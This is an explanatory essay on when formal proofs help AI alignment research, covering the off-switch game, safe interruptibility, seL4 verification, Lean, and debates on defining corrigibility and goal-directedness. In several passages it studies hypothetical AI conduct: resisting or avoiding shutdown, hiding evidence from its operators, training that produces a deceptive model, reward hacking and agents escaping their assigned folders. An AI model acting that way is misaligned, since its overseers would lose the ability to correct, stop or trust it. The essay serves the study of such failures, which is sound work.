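# Formal theorems in AI alignment research: when they are worth their cost

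## What formalising an alignment claim involves

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what their designers and users intend, and that accept correction when they do not. Most of the work consists of experiments on existing models. A smaller part uses definitions and proofs, and researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about how large that part should be.

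The field took its main terms from ordinary talk about people, and they do not transfer cleanly to software. A person who deceives believes one thing and tries to get someone else to believe another, but researchers have no agreed test for when a neural network believes or tries. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021), a post on a forum for alignment researchers, lists deception among the topics on which the field still had to clear up its confusion. The word "goal" is just as hard to apply to software. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, once asked how anyone would program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible, and had no answer. Diamond is simple enough to define as carbon atoms each bound to four others, but the program would have to find those atoms inside its own model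 of the world, and keep finding them after it had learned to describe the world in protons, neutrons and electrons.

Corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it, poses a different problem because its existing exact definitions disagree. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues ask whether an AI would rather wait for a person's verdict than act at once. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong ask whether interruptions have a lasting effect on what an AI learns. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes penalising any opening move that permanently removes future options, to discourage an AI both from blocking its shutdown and from shutting itself down.

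Formalisation means restating a concept or claim in mathematics precise enough for someone to derive its consequences. It comes in degrees.

### Levels of precision

One alignment claim is that an AI that is unsure what people want will let itself be switched off. The table states this claim at seven levels. *U* is how much good the AI's planned action would do the human, and it is negative if the action would do harm.

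| Level | The claim at that level |
|---|---|
| Informal argument | An AI that doubts its grasp of human wishes has reason to keep its off switch working, because a person's decision to press it is evidence about those wishes. |
| Formal definition | "Unsure": the AI gives some probability to *U* > 0 and some to *U* < 0. "Lets itself be switched off": it announces the action and waits, although it could act at once. |
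| Formal model | A robot can act at once (worth *U*), switch itself off (worth 0), or wait for a human who knows *U* and either permits the action or presses the switch. |
| Conjecture | If the human permits the action exactly when *U* is not negative, an unsure robot does better by waiting than by either alternative. |
| Theorem proved on paper | The same sentence, with a proof that other researchers can read. |
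| Machine-checked proof | The same sentence in a formal language, with a proof that a program has verified step by step. |
| Formal verification of a running system | On this hardware, the compiled controller of this robot never executes an instruction that disconnects its off switch. |

The informal argument is easy to make, but it has an equally plausible rival. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, summarised the rival by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so almost any task gives it a reason to resist being switched off. Others replied that a machine will not resist unless someone programs it to preserve itself. People can trade such arguments for years, partly because each side can picture a different machine.

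A definition takes some of that freedom away. Informally, it is unclear whether an AI that does not care if its switch works "lets itself be switched off". An earlier attempt, by Soares and colleagues in 2015, got at best an AI indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. That does not meet the definition in the table, which requires the AI to prefer waiting. At this level, someone must also judge whether the definition still means what people meant by the word, which no calculation can settle.

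A formal model is a simplified mathematical situation in which someone can calculate or prove a claim, and the work is in choosing what to leave out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left out any penalty for disabling the switch, any second human and any uncertainty the human might have about the robot's plans. They kept one feature they call crucial, which is that the human's decision depends on *U*. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would never strictly prefer to wait.

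Once the model is fixed, the claim becomes a conjecture, a precise statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A counterexample can now refute it, so the work is to look for one. Counterexamples turn up quickly for natural extensions of the off-switch claim. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* reports that an AI that knows things the human does not will sometimes avoid shutdown, even when it is helping a perfectly rational human. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of corrigible AI systems need not be corrigible as a group.

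The conjecture in the table became a theorem, a statement proved to follow from stated assumptions, when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved it in 2016. The proof covers every belief that fits the definition of "unsure", including those nobody would have thought to try. A theorem needs a proof, and also readers careful enough to find mistakes in it. The same paper has a small mistake in its proof sketch for a corollary, which states that if the robot has no doubt about *U*, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational. The sketch uses a two-case formula for what the robot gains by waiting, but the 2016 text has the two cases swapped, so the printed formula never gives a negative gain, however badly the human chooses. Swapping them back repairs the argument, except when the action is worth exactly zero and every choice ties. Neither the mistake nor this exception affects the main theorem.

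Proof assistants are programs in which people write definitions and proofs and have them checked. Alignment researchers mostly use one called Lean. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains that Lean treats each theorem as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof then means checking that the object has the right type. Users rarely write such objects by hand. They give higher-level commands called tactics, which generate the detailed steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic therefore cannot make a false theorem pass. However, the user must handle every detail, including those a human reader would accept without proof.

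Lean checks only the proof. Someone still has to translate the theorem into Lean, and *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* states that no general automatic method can tell whether the translation is right, so human experts have to judge. For the off-switch theorem, this translation check would start with a condition that the printed statement omits, which is that the robot's expected value for its action must exist and be finite. Otherwise, the comparison between waiting and acting can break down. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that having people check the statement while Lean checks the proof is still worthwhile, because a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof. He adds that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

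No machine-checked version of the off-switch theorem seems to exist. The closest work is *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), which uses Lean to formalise games between programs that can read each other's source code. A sceptical reader must examine ten definitions and trust an outside library, but can rely on Lean's kernel to check the long self-referential proofs.

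Formal verification is a proof that a program or system meets its specification, a precise description of how it must behave. According to Lean's textbook, there is no sharp line between this and ordinary mathematics. Once someone has described the system in mathematical terms, its correctness is one more theorem. Writing that description is the hard part. The best-known success is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the innermost layer of software that controls what every other program may do. Its developers proved that the C code behaves exactly as specified, and on some processors they extended the proof to the binary code. They report no functional defect in the roughly 10,000 verified lines since 2009. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted, including working hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of start-up code.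 The developers still run tests, partly to find out whether the specification describes what they wanted.

The table's last row no longer includes the phrase "unsure what people want", because a specification has to refer to something in the system, and a trained neural network has no line of code that represents its uncertainty. The claim is now much more certain but also much narrower.

### Agents, training procedures and deployed systems

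"Provably corrigible" can describe an idealised agent, a training procedure or a particular deployed system, and a proof about one of these does not by itself apply to the others.

The robot in the off-switch game is an idealised agent. By assumption, it calculates expected values without error and aims at what is good for the human. The theorem has no bearing on whether any known training method would produce such a system.

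Q-learning is a method by which a program learns, through trial and error, how much reward each action brings in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong proved that operators can repeatedly interrupt a Q-learning program and it will still end up choosing the actions that would be best if it were never interrupted again, so it does not learn to avoid interruption. The proof requires a finite world in which every situation is reachable from every other, and a learner that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it describes the limit of endless training and not the program's behaviour at any earlier point. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, notes that two other common kinds of learner, Sarsa and policy-gradient methods, lack this property of Q-learning, though a simple modification sometimes supplies it.

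MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) described Orseau and Armstrong's result as a new angle on corrigibility. That result and the off-switch theorem support different claims because they rest on different assumptions. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has already written down the correct reward, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who proved the off-switch theorem, assume that the human cannot. The off-switch theorem therefore depends on the agent's uncertainty about what the human wants, which plays no part in Orseau and Armstrong's Q-learning proof.

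The seL4 proofs cover deployed software, but only in the configurations that the developers list. The developers have found defects in other configurations, such as the one for several processor cores, though fewer than in ordinary software. Even for a single system, "verified" can mean different things. Andronick points out in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that people use the word for anything from "this program never divides by zero" to "all its behaviour matches the specification".

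### Where the call for mathematics came from

Much of the case for proofs in alignment goes back to MIRI, and Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, summarised it in two posts in autumn 2013. The earlier post, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), is mostly a warning drawn from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption scheme could also factor very large numbers. Cryptographers called such schemes provably secure, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the scheme much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message, which Rabin's formal requirements had not covered. Proofs can also be wrong. Boldyreva and colleagues published a signature scheme with a four-page security proof in 2007, and Hwang and colleagues broke it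 two years later.

Muehlhauser expected the same of "Friendly AI", as aligned AI was then called. He thought nobody could be certain that a specification of friendliness captured everything people care about, or that the reasoning built on it was free of error. He still concluded that an AI system with a correctness proof might work and that one without would certainly fail. The cryptographic cases support only the first claim. He did not expect anyone to verify a whole system, but suggested that it might be possible to prove a top layer of control correct.

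In MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, Muehlhauser described how such work should progress. Philosophers had argued for centuries about how anyone learns what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others stated the question mathematically and showed that data can sometimes answer it without experiments, and engineers then wrote software that does so in seconds. Muehlhauser placed each problem of Friendly AI at some stage of this process. He thought people were fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without losing something. His example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for predicting any computable pattern, which some very able thinkers had mistaken for a complete theory of learning from experience. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, proposed to the British government's research agency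 ARIA that scientific models of the world combined with mathematical proofs might make powerful AI safe. ARIA merged that area into a broader one on trust in August 2026.

Researchers disagree about whether to put mathematics first when time is limited. Those who would do so worry about failures that tests would miss. MIRI cites Bird and Layzell, who in 2002 had a search program design an oscillator and got a circuit that worked as a radio, picking up the signal of a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless someone had thought to simulate radio waves. On this view, a system cleverer than its testers will find more such unexpected solutions, so people must understand why it works before they run it, and anyone who could not write the program even with unlimited computing power does not yet understand it. Sceptics answer that understanding a problem is different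 from formalising it. "What matters is deconfusion, not formalization", adamShimi wrote in reply to Muehlhauser's second post, adding that most of the field's big insights came from less formal thinking and that a formalism tends to look more serious than the intuition beneath it. If advanced AI arrives soon and is built from neural networks, theorems about ideal agents may come too late and describe the wrong kind of system. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Pearl's work was itself a case of deconfusion, and that MIRI had never set out to turn all of philosophy into mathematics. Both camps want to clarify the concepts, but they disagree about how often that takes a theorem and whether there is time to prove one.

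## Deciding whether a question calls for a theorem

Experiments are usually quicker than proofs, so a researcher trying to prove something needs a reason to think that experiments will not settle the question. "Why theorems?", a forum post by DragonGod, gives several reasons. The post is about arguments that a powerful AI system will not cause a catastrophe, and DragonGod wanted these arguments to do things that test results cannot.

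The argument should still hold after developers make the system more capable, and in situations unlike any it met in training. It should deserve very high confidence, because there may be little room for error. It should also carry over to any systems that the first one builds, so that people need not check each from scratch. A theorem can do all of this because its conclusion holds wherever its assumptions do. The off-switch theorem, for example, applies to a robot of any intelligence that meets its assumptions. A test gives evidence only about the cases tried and similar ones. DragonGod added that the theorem's assumptions must describe the real system, and admitted that this is a lot to ask.

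Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro make a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that developers should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, so that it provably satisfies requirements written by people. They call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. On their view, an unproved system could still turn out to be safe, but nobody could guarantee it beforehand.

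### One attempt or many

DragonGod accepted that theorems matter less if AI improves gradually, because developers can learn from each generation before they deploy the next. DragonGod expected gradual improvement, but thought that most of the danger lay in the case where abilities jump.

In a chat published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why he thinks trial and error will fail. Developers correct a model by labelling its bad outputs and retraining it, which they cannot do after an output that has killed them. They could train the system while it is still weak, but he doubts that the training would last. Suppose they teach a young AI that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain special contexts, then make it far more capable without retraining. He expects the arithmetic it has learned everywhere else to override the exception.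 Similarly, he expects training against manipulation to fail once the AI understands people well enough to manipulate them unnoticed. *AGI Ruin* calls the first attempt at which failure would be fatal the "first critical try".

One anonymous participant in the chat disagreed, and thought that faults of this kind would show up in weaker systems and that a useful AI would need deeper correction than a patch for each visible problem. A commenter on DragonGod's post went further and argued that any proof will leave out something important, so people who believe they have only one attempt should work on getting more. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) supports this side, predicting that there will be no distinct "AGI moment" and no single insight that solves safety. It recommends several layers of imperfect safeguards, with work on them both before and after deployment.

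DragonGod replied that data should improve theories and not replace them, and the commenter agreed. That leaves whether a failure would be survivable, which varies from one question to the next. Yudkowsky's story about arithmetic is a prediction that nobody can check yet for the systems he has in mind. If he is right, theorems have a problem too, because someone has to check their assumptions on today's systems, and those assumptions may also fail in more capable ones.

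### Finding the right statement

Another commenter, harfe, objected that researchers do not know which theorems they want, and that formulating the right one is probably harder than proving it. DragonGod strongly disagreed and suggested selection theorems as candidates. These describe what kinds of agent a given training environment tends to produce. But DragonGod had not yet formulated any, and attributed this to needing more mathematical training.

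The record so far supports harfe. The exact definitions of corrigibility still conflict, and even much simpler terms are hard to define. In a forum discussion of a wager about formally verifying a lock, one commenter pointed out that a robot arm could take the key from the owner's pocket and open the lock with it, so the parties would have to decide in advance whether that counts as picking. Another answered that any specification will have holes its writers did not foresee, so defining "pick a lock" is a large part of the work. AI systems now write much more verified code than they did. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny and 27% in Lean, but someone must still decide what the code should do.

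### When training departs from the mathematics

A statement can also look right but rest on an assumption nobody noticed. One commenter imagined a team that proves its training process will produce a corrigible AI, runs the proof through an automated checker, and dies when it switches the AI on. The proof used differential equations, which treat training as a smooth path, but real training moves in separate steps, and at one delicate point a step carried the AI to the wrong side.

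For example, suppose that training adjusts a single number *x* to minimize the error (*x*² − 1)²/4. The error is lowest at *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, with a hump between them at 0, and its slope is *x*³ − *x*. A smooth descent from *x* = 2 stops at 1 and never crosses the hump. Real training subtracts the slope multiplied by a step size. At *x* = 2 the slope is 6, so a step size of 0.5 moves *x* by 3 to −1, where the slope is zero and training stops. If 1 stands for a corrigible AI and −1 for a deceptive one, the team gets the deceptive AI even though the theorem about the smooth path is true. With a step size of 0.1, *x* goes from 2 to 1.4, then to about 1.27, and settles at 1, as it does on the smooth path.

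Mathematicians can fix this by proving a result about discrete steps of limited size, but only once somebody has realised that step size matters. The commenter listed other things such a proof might leave out, including rounding errors, memory faults and contractors who forget part of the training schedule.

DragonGod answered that a theorem whose assumptions do not fit reality is a bad theorem, and gave coherence theorems as an example. These theorems describe how a rational agent must choose. They assume that the agent can rank all its options and that its preferences never change, so they do not apply to people. Researchers should start with simple results that assume very little, and test each one before building on it.

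Testing a theorem's assumptions by experiment is sensible, but needing to do so weakens the claim that theorems hold as systems grow and in situations unlike training. The experiments confirm the assumptions only for present systems in present conditions. The theorem still helps, because researchers can recheck a short list of assumptions instead of facing an open-ended worry about what a larger system might do.

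### Can theorems reach neural networks?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Vanessa Kosoy argued about proofs of AGI safety in the comments under *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. Hatfield-Dodds, who was halfway through a PhD on software testing and verification when he joined the AI company Anthropic, thought there were many separate, fatal objections to such proofs. He offered $1,000 to anyone who could solve a far easier problem.

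The problem concerned EfficientNet, a standard design for image-recognition networks, trained to read handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy. Entrants had to prove, without running the network, how much its probability for any digit could change when one pixel of an image changed by the smallest possible amount. Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet that nobody would manage this by 2025, or anything similar for a language model of GPT-3's class by 2040. He did not think success would help much, because a theorem covers only what its formal system describes. His examples included Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts computer memory through an electrical side effect that formal models of a processor leave out.

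Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on mathematical theories of learning and agency, replied that he had attacked a straw man. She wanted a theory built on general assumptions about the world and about people, such as that people are approximately rational, rather than theorems about particular sets of images. Such a theory could explain which factors make a network vulnerable to small changes in an image. Most of its results would be qualitative, and experiments could quantify some of them.

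Both conceded some points. Hatfield-Dodds apologised for how his comment had come across and called formal specification a substantial advance over informal argument. He wrote that being able to state theorems about AGI "seems absolutely necessary for success", though not close to sufficient. Kosoy agreed that a theory is only as good as its assumptions and that an attack outside its model can still succeed. She also accepted that people had not yet proved enough about large models.

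Hatfield-Dodds and Kosoy still disagreed about whether proofs could cover realistic systems. Hatfield-Dodds thought that safety proofs about simplified systems could not give reliable guarantees about large ones, and that any plan to prove corrigibility for a program like DeepMind's game-playing MuZero was doomed. He said that realistic assumptions about biased humans were too hard to formalise and that large models were far beyond existing proof methods. Kosoy thought that developers would probably choose designs that make proofs easier. She also expected some qualitative properties to hold across whole classes of design, including those built only for performance, and she saw no need for a detailed model of human bias. An AI might even produce some proofs while running, with a trustworthy part that acts on another part's proposals only if given a proof that they are safe.

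One response to the prize gave each of them some support. A commenter called Maxwell suggested setting the network's first layers to turn every pixel pure black or pure white before the rest of the network processes it. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, and his cut-off lay between 127 and 128. In binary these are 01111111 and 10000000, so changing the last digit can never push a pixel across the cut-off, and the largest possible change in any probability is zero. The proof is short because Maxwell designed the network to make it short, as Kosoy recommended. But it gives no information about networks trained in the ordinary way. Hatfield-Dodds said he would gladly pay if the method worked, but that it was nothing like a safety proof anyone cares about.

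By 2024, Hatfield-Dodds was arguing for a mixture of methods that includes verification. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he objects to schemes in which a program proves an AI safe relative to a model of the world, because someone must then show that the model is accurate. He would rather spend that time asking directly what could go wrong. His example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro to require DNA synthesis machines to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says biologists do not know what all the DNA in the human body is, and he compares the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

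### Whether proof-first projects can compete

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that software with explicit, verified rules can outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Quinn Dougherty had raised a similar worry under DragonGod's post, using the example of blockchains, shared ledgers that can run programs handling money. Ethereum's developers moved fast and designed its programming language to appeal to web developers, and hacks and other security failures cost its users hundreds of millions of dollars. Dougherty reasoned that if theory brought any advantage at all, a blockchain built with proofs in mind should have beaten Ethereum. A group that split off from the Ethereum team built such a blockchain, Cardano, but it did not outcompete Ethereum.

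Dougherty pointed out a weakness in his own example. Ethereum was the first blockchain to support sufficiently flexible programs, and that head start may have been too large for any technically better system to overcome. Another commenter thought people overrate such head starts and expected the more secure systems to attract more business eventually.

The comparison also measures popularity, which is a poor guide to safety. Ethereum survived its hacks, whereas DragonGod's argument is about failures that nobody survives. But the comparison is relevant to whether a developer who waits for proofs can keep up with one who does not. Dougherty looked further back for cases where practice came before theory and found a mixed record. Central banks existed for centuries before macroeconomics, but logicians worked out the theory of computation decades before the processors it describes. He still saw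 very little hope in a plan that needs deployed AI systems to match specifications everyone agrees on. DragonGod accepted the likeness to Cardano and called theorems a pessimistic bet, worth making because it would not fail for the same reasons as the others.

### What a conditional theorem is worth

Safety theorems usually take the form "if X, the system is safe", where X is all the assumptions together. DragonGod thought such a theorem was most useful to people who are much more confident in X than they already were in the system's safety. For example, harfe would be comfortable switching on an AI that is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, even though nobody has proved the conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

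Suppose that a researcher is 70% confident in X. Suppose also that, given X, there is a 95% chance that the proof and its translation into formal terms are both right. Then

P(safe) ≥ 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665.

The figure is a minimum because the system might be safe even if X is false or the proof is wrong. It raises the estimate of a researcher who previously put the chance of safety at 0.4, but not of one who had already reached 0.8 on other evidence. The theorem would raise the second researcher's estimate only if confidence in X exceeded 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84.

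The first researcher should also be careful, because a 0.4 chance of safety and a 0.7 chance of X cannot both be right once the theorem connects them. The researcher might conclude either that the system is safer than it seemed or that X is less likely than it seemed. The theorem is good news only if the researcher has separate grounds for believing X, such as experiments.

The calculation also shows where more work would help. Perfect checking of the proof and its translation would raise 0.95 to 1, but the minimum only to 0.7. Any further gain has to come from X, which is often a long list of assumptions. Seven independent assumptions that are each 95% likely have only a 70% chance of all being true. A minimum of 0.99 requires at least 0.99 both for X and for the proof and translation, so the very high confidence that DragonGod wanted is hard to reach.

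X must also include the assumption that nothing goes wrong outside what the proof covers. In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software announced five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries made by CE Labs, a company that uses formal verification. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software contests this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), though it is a party to the dispute. A flaw just outside the verified code can do as much damage to someone relying on the libraries as one inside it.

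Sometimes everyone knows that X is false. harfe imagined a proof that a program is corrigible in a world that obeys Newton's physics. The formula then gives a minimum of zero, but the proof could still be strong evidence, because software may behave the same way under Newton's laws as under quantum mechanics. Using the proof this way requires a separate argument that a small error in X makes little difference to the conclusion. In the training example above, an apparently small error about step size reversed the conclusion.

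### Criteria for choosing

These disagreements suggest four things to ask about a research question. The first is whether researchers can observe the failure safely. If so, they can usually learn more from a week of testing than from a month of proof. The second is whether the claim has to cover cases that nobody will test.

It also matters whether the system optimises against the test. Suppose researchers find a pattern in a network's internal activity that tracks whether a statement is true. The pattern is useful while they only measure it. If they train the network until its answers agree with the pattern, they may get an honest network, or one that represents the truth in a different pattern. A more capable network has more ways to represent the truth elsewhere, so passing the test is weaker evidence that it is honest.

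Finally, the terms should be stable, meaning that informed people agree on what each term covers and do not expect to redefine it soon. The table applies these criteria to three questions.

| Question | Can researchers observe the failure safely? | Does the system optimise against the test? | Must the claim cover untested cases? | Are the terms stable? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a chatbot agree with users who state a false belief? | Yes | Not unless developers train on it | No, a good sample is enough | Mostly | Experiment |
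| Can an AI agent change files outside the folder assigned to it? | Yes, on an isolated machine | It may, if a way out helps with its task | Yes, one gap is enough | Yes | Proof about the access-control code, plus tests |
| Will an AI that accepts shutdown in tests accept it when it could prevent it? | Not with a very capable AI | Possibly | Yes | No | Definition and small formal model |

Researchers can test the chatbot by sending it a thousand false statements and counting the replies that agree. If developers have trained the chatbot on those statements, researchers can write new ones. A theorem would need a mathematical description of both the network and its users, and would probably give a less useful answer than the count.

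Tests will also find many of the gaps that would let an agent reach other files. But an agent that tries thousands of routes may find one that the testers missed, so a proof covering every case is worthwhile. This proof is feasible because it concerns ordinary code, not the neural network. "Folder" and "change" have exact meanings in an operating system, and the seL4 developers have proved comparable properties of their system. Hatfield-Dodds's point about attacks on the hardware still applies.

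The shutdown question has the strongest case for a theorem on every criterion except the stability of its terms. Anyone who proved a result today would have to pick one definition of corrigibility, and a critic could reject that definition without reading the proof. Some researchers doubt that the question needs mathematics. One forum commenter wanted only AI systems that do useful work without preventing people from changing the systems' goals, and saw no obstacle to building them through ordinary engineering. Experiments on current models can test part of that view, but Yudkowsky doubts that such training would last in systems that nobody can yet test. For those systems, researchers first need a definition of accepting shutdown that both he and his critics agree captures their dispute.

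## Writing a definition that fits the concept

No proof can show that a definition of accepting shutdown is right, but some ways of choosing one are better than others. In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a method he called explication, which replaces a vague concept with an exact one that can serve the same purpose. According to Carnap, nobody can state the vague concept exactly, but before replacing it we should make it "as clear as possible by informal explanations and examples" (quoted in De Benedetto 2023).

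Brun (2016) describes explication as re-engineering a concept for the purposes of theory, and thinks it is a mistake to treat the result as an ordinary definition. Unlike a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, an explication may change that use. Mineralogists, for example, follow Friedrich Mohs in calling one mineral harder than another if the first scratches the second. By that test diamond is harder than steel, although a steel hammer can shatter a diamond.

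According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap held that a new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in the contexts that matter, more exact, and more fruitful, which for him meant more useful for stating general laws or theorems. Simplicity matters only between candidates that do equally well on the other criteria. These criteria can conflict, because a concept often becomes more fruitful by moving away from ordinary use, as hardness did. If it moves too far, the theorems are true but no longer address the original concern.

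More precision is not always better. Carnap allowed that some psychological concepts may have no good numerical version, and that researchers might do better to compare or classify cases. The same may be true of "deception" and "goal".

### Measuring information

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives a fictional example of a reasonable-looking formula that fails. Engineers want to send a secret message *X*, and an enemy can see a signal *Y*. To measure how much *Y* reveals about *X*, they choose correlation, a standard statistic that is easy to calculate. They design the system so that the correlation is zero, but the enemy still reads the messages.

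A variable can be uncorrelated with a secret and still reveal it. Let the secret *X* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let *Y* = *X*². Correlation is zero whenever the average of *XY* equals the average of *X* times the average of *Y*. Here *X* and *XY* = *X*³ both average 0, so the correlation is zero. Yet *X* determines *Y*, and an enemy who sees *Y* = 0 knows that *X* = 0.

Claude Shannon's measure, mutual information, does better. It is the number of bits that someone saves in learning *X* by already knowing *Y*. Three equally likely messages take log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits on average. If *Y* is 0, which happens a third of the time, there is nothing left to learn. If *Y* is 1, two equally likely messages remain, which takes one more bit. The average remaining is 2/3 of a bit, so

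I(*X*; *Y*) = 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits.

Wentworth traces the difference to the reasons behind each formula. One reason to use correlation is that it is zero when two variables are independent. But the same is true of the correlation between *e*^*X* and *e*^*Y*, whose square in this example is about 0.07, so this is no reason to pick the first formula over the second. Shannon's argument about message length, by contrast, leads to one formula. Adam Shimi compared the reasons to a set of equations and the definition to their solution. If the equations have many solutions, it is misleading to pick one and call it the answer.

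One commenter replied that mutual information errs in the opposite direction. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a random-looking string that nobody can feasibly work backwards from. Suppose the enemy sees only the hash of a long random message. The mutual information is high because someone with unlimited computing power could hash every possible message until one matched, but no real enemy can do this. The commenter suggested keeping track of which way a formula errs. Requiring zero correlation can let a real leak through. Requiring zero mutual information would prevent that, but it would also rule out most modern encryption, which relies on some calculations being too hard to carry out.

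Mutual information counts facts that an AI could never extract from its inputs. Overcounting is the safer error for engineers guarding a secret, but it is more of a problem for a researcher who wants to know what the AI can work out.

Another commenter pointed out that mutual information ignores how much a fact matters. Suppose someone has to guess a whole number from 1 to 10. Learning whether it is odd or even gives one bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5. With no information, the best guess has an average squared error of 8.25. The first fact reduces this only to 8, but the second reduces it to 2. Mutual information is therefore a poor definition to use when deciding which facts to collect, although it is a good one for keeping secrets.

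### From examples to a formula

A researcher could try Wentworth's and Shimi's advice on "accepts shutdown". Wentworth recommends starting with at least three uses of the concept that are as different as possible. He considers them one at a time, because each makes certain requirements obvious, and then checks whether those requirements make sense for the others. Here the uses might be a chatbot told to stop in the middle of an answer, an agent running a long job on many computers, and an AI helping to design its successor. From the chatbot, the researcher might conclude that accepting shutdown means halting when told. That is not enough for the agent, which might halt on one computer and keep running on the rest. In the third case, the researcher has to decide whether an AI accepts shutdown if it stops on request but builds a successor that will not.

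Shimi suggests listing examples that fit the concept and examples that do not, and trying to explain it without mathematics. An agent that saves its files and then stops probably belongs on the first list, and one that talks its operator out of ordering it to stop belongs on the second. A crashed program is harder to place, because it stopped without accepting anything. Shimi learned from Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, to stay informal for a while, until the ideas become definite.

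Each part of a formula needs a reason. If a definition requires the AI to halt within ten seconds, someone should be able to explain why five or twenty would be wrong, or show that the results do not depend on the number. When a reader asked Wentworth why there should be only one correct definition, he answered that the reasons may support a set of definitions, or one with fuzzy edges, but that the mathematics should then describe that set or fuzziness.

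The researcher should then assume that the definition is wrong and look for a counterexample. Shimi looked for cases in which his own definition of a goal barely distinguished the goal from its opposite. For shutdown, one counterexample is an AI that always halts when told to but hides any evidence that would lead its operators to shut it down.

### Shimi's own premature formula

Shimi's warnings came partly from his attempt to define goal-directedness, the extent to which a system's behaviour aims at a goal. Many arguments that AI could be dangerous depend on this concept, because a system that pursues almost any goal hard enough has some reason to acquire resources or deceive people. In *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, he imagined knowing everything a program would do in each of a finite set of environments. He treated a goal as a set of states to reach, and gave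 each possible goal four separate scores for how complicated it is, how reliably the program reaches it (with a deduction if random moves would reach it too), how directly the program gets there, and how well the goal explains the program's actions.

For the last score, Shimi compared the action the program takes at each step with the best action for the goal. If *q* is the value of an action for reaching the goal, the error at that step is

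(*q* of the best action − *q* of the action taken) / *q* of the best action,

and he averaged this over all the steps. Wentworth objected in the comments that nothing justified this formula over many others, such as one that takes the logarithm of *q* first. He also noticed that adding the same number to every value changes the score, although the program would still prefer the same actions by the same margins.

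The effect can be large. Shimi's program loses one point for every step before it reaches the goal, so its values are negative. Suppose the best action is worth −4 and the program takes one worth −6.

| Added to every value | Best action | Action taken | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 96 | 94 | 0.02 |

The goal and the behaviour are the same in every row. With Shimi's own values the error is negative, as if the program had done better than the best possible action. Wentworth called such a formula a proxy. It may follow the concept well enough until someone has a reason to improve the score, and then it fails. The same happens in reward hacking, when an AI earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Here, anyone who wanted a goal to look like a good explanation could add a large constant.

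More than one formula fixes this fault. Suppose there is a third action, worth −8. Dividing by the gap between the best and worst values gives an error of 2/4 = 0.5, while dividing by the gap between the best and average values gives 2/2 = 1. Adding a constant to every action's value changes neither result, so a researcher would still need some other reason to choose between the formulas.

Wentworth objected to the title as well. A sufficient statistic summarises everything in the data that bears on a question, but Shimi had argued only that his scores were relevant, not that they captured everything relevant. Shimi at first defended the claim as a useful way to make the research concrete. After a private conversation he agreed with Wentworth and began looking for arguments that would leave only one possible formula.

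Shimi later described two traps for people who, like him, come from mathematics or theoretical computer science. One is getting attached to a formula. Researchers hurry to write one down, then study the formula and forget the concept. He had once argued in a post that he did not need to look at how people would use the idea of goal-directedness, but later decided he was wrong. He now treats feeling certain about a formula as a warning, and recommends building several models that contradict each other so that researchers can't settle on the first.

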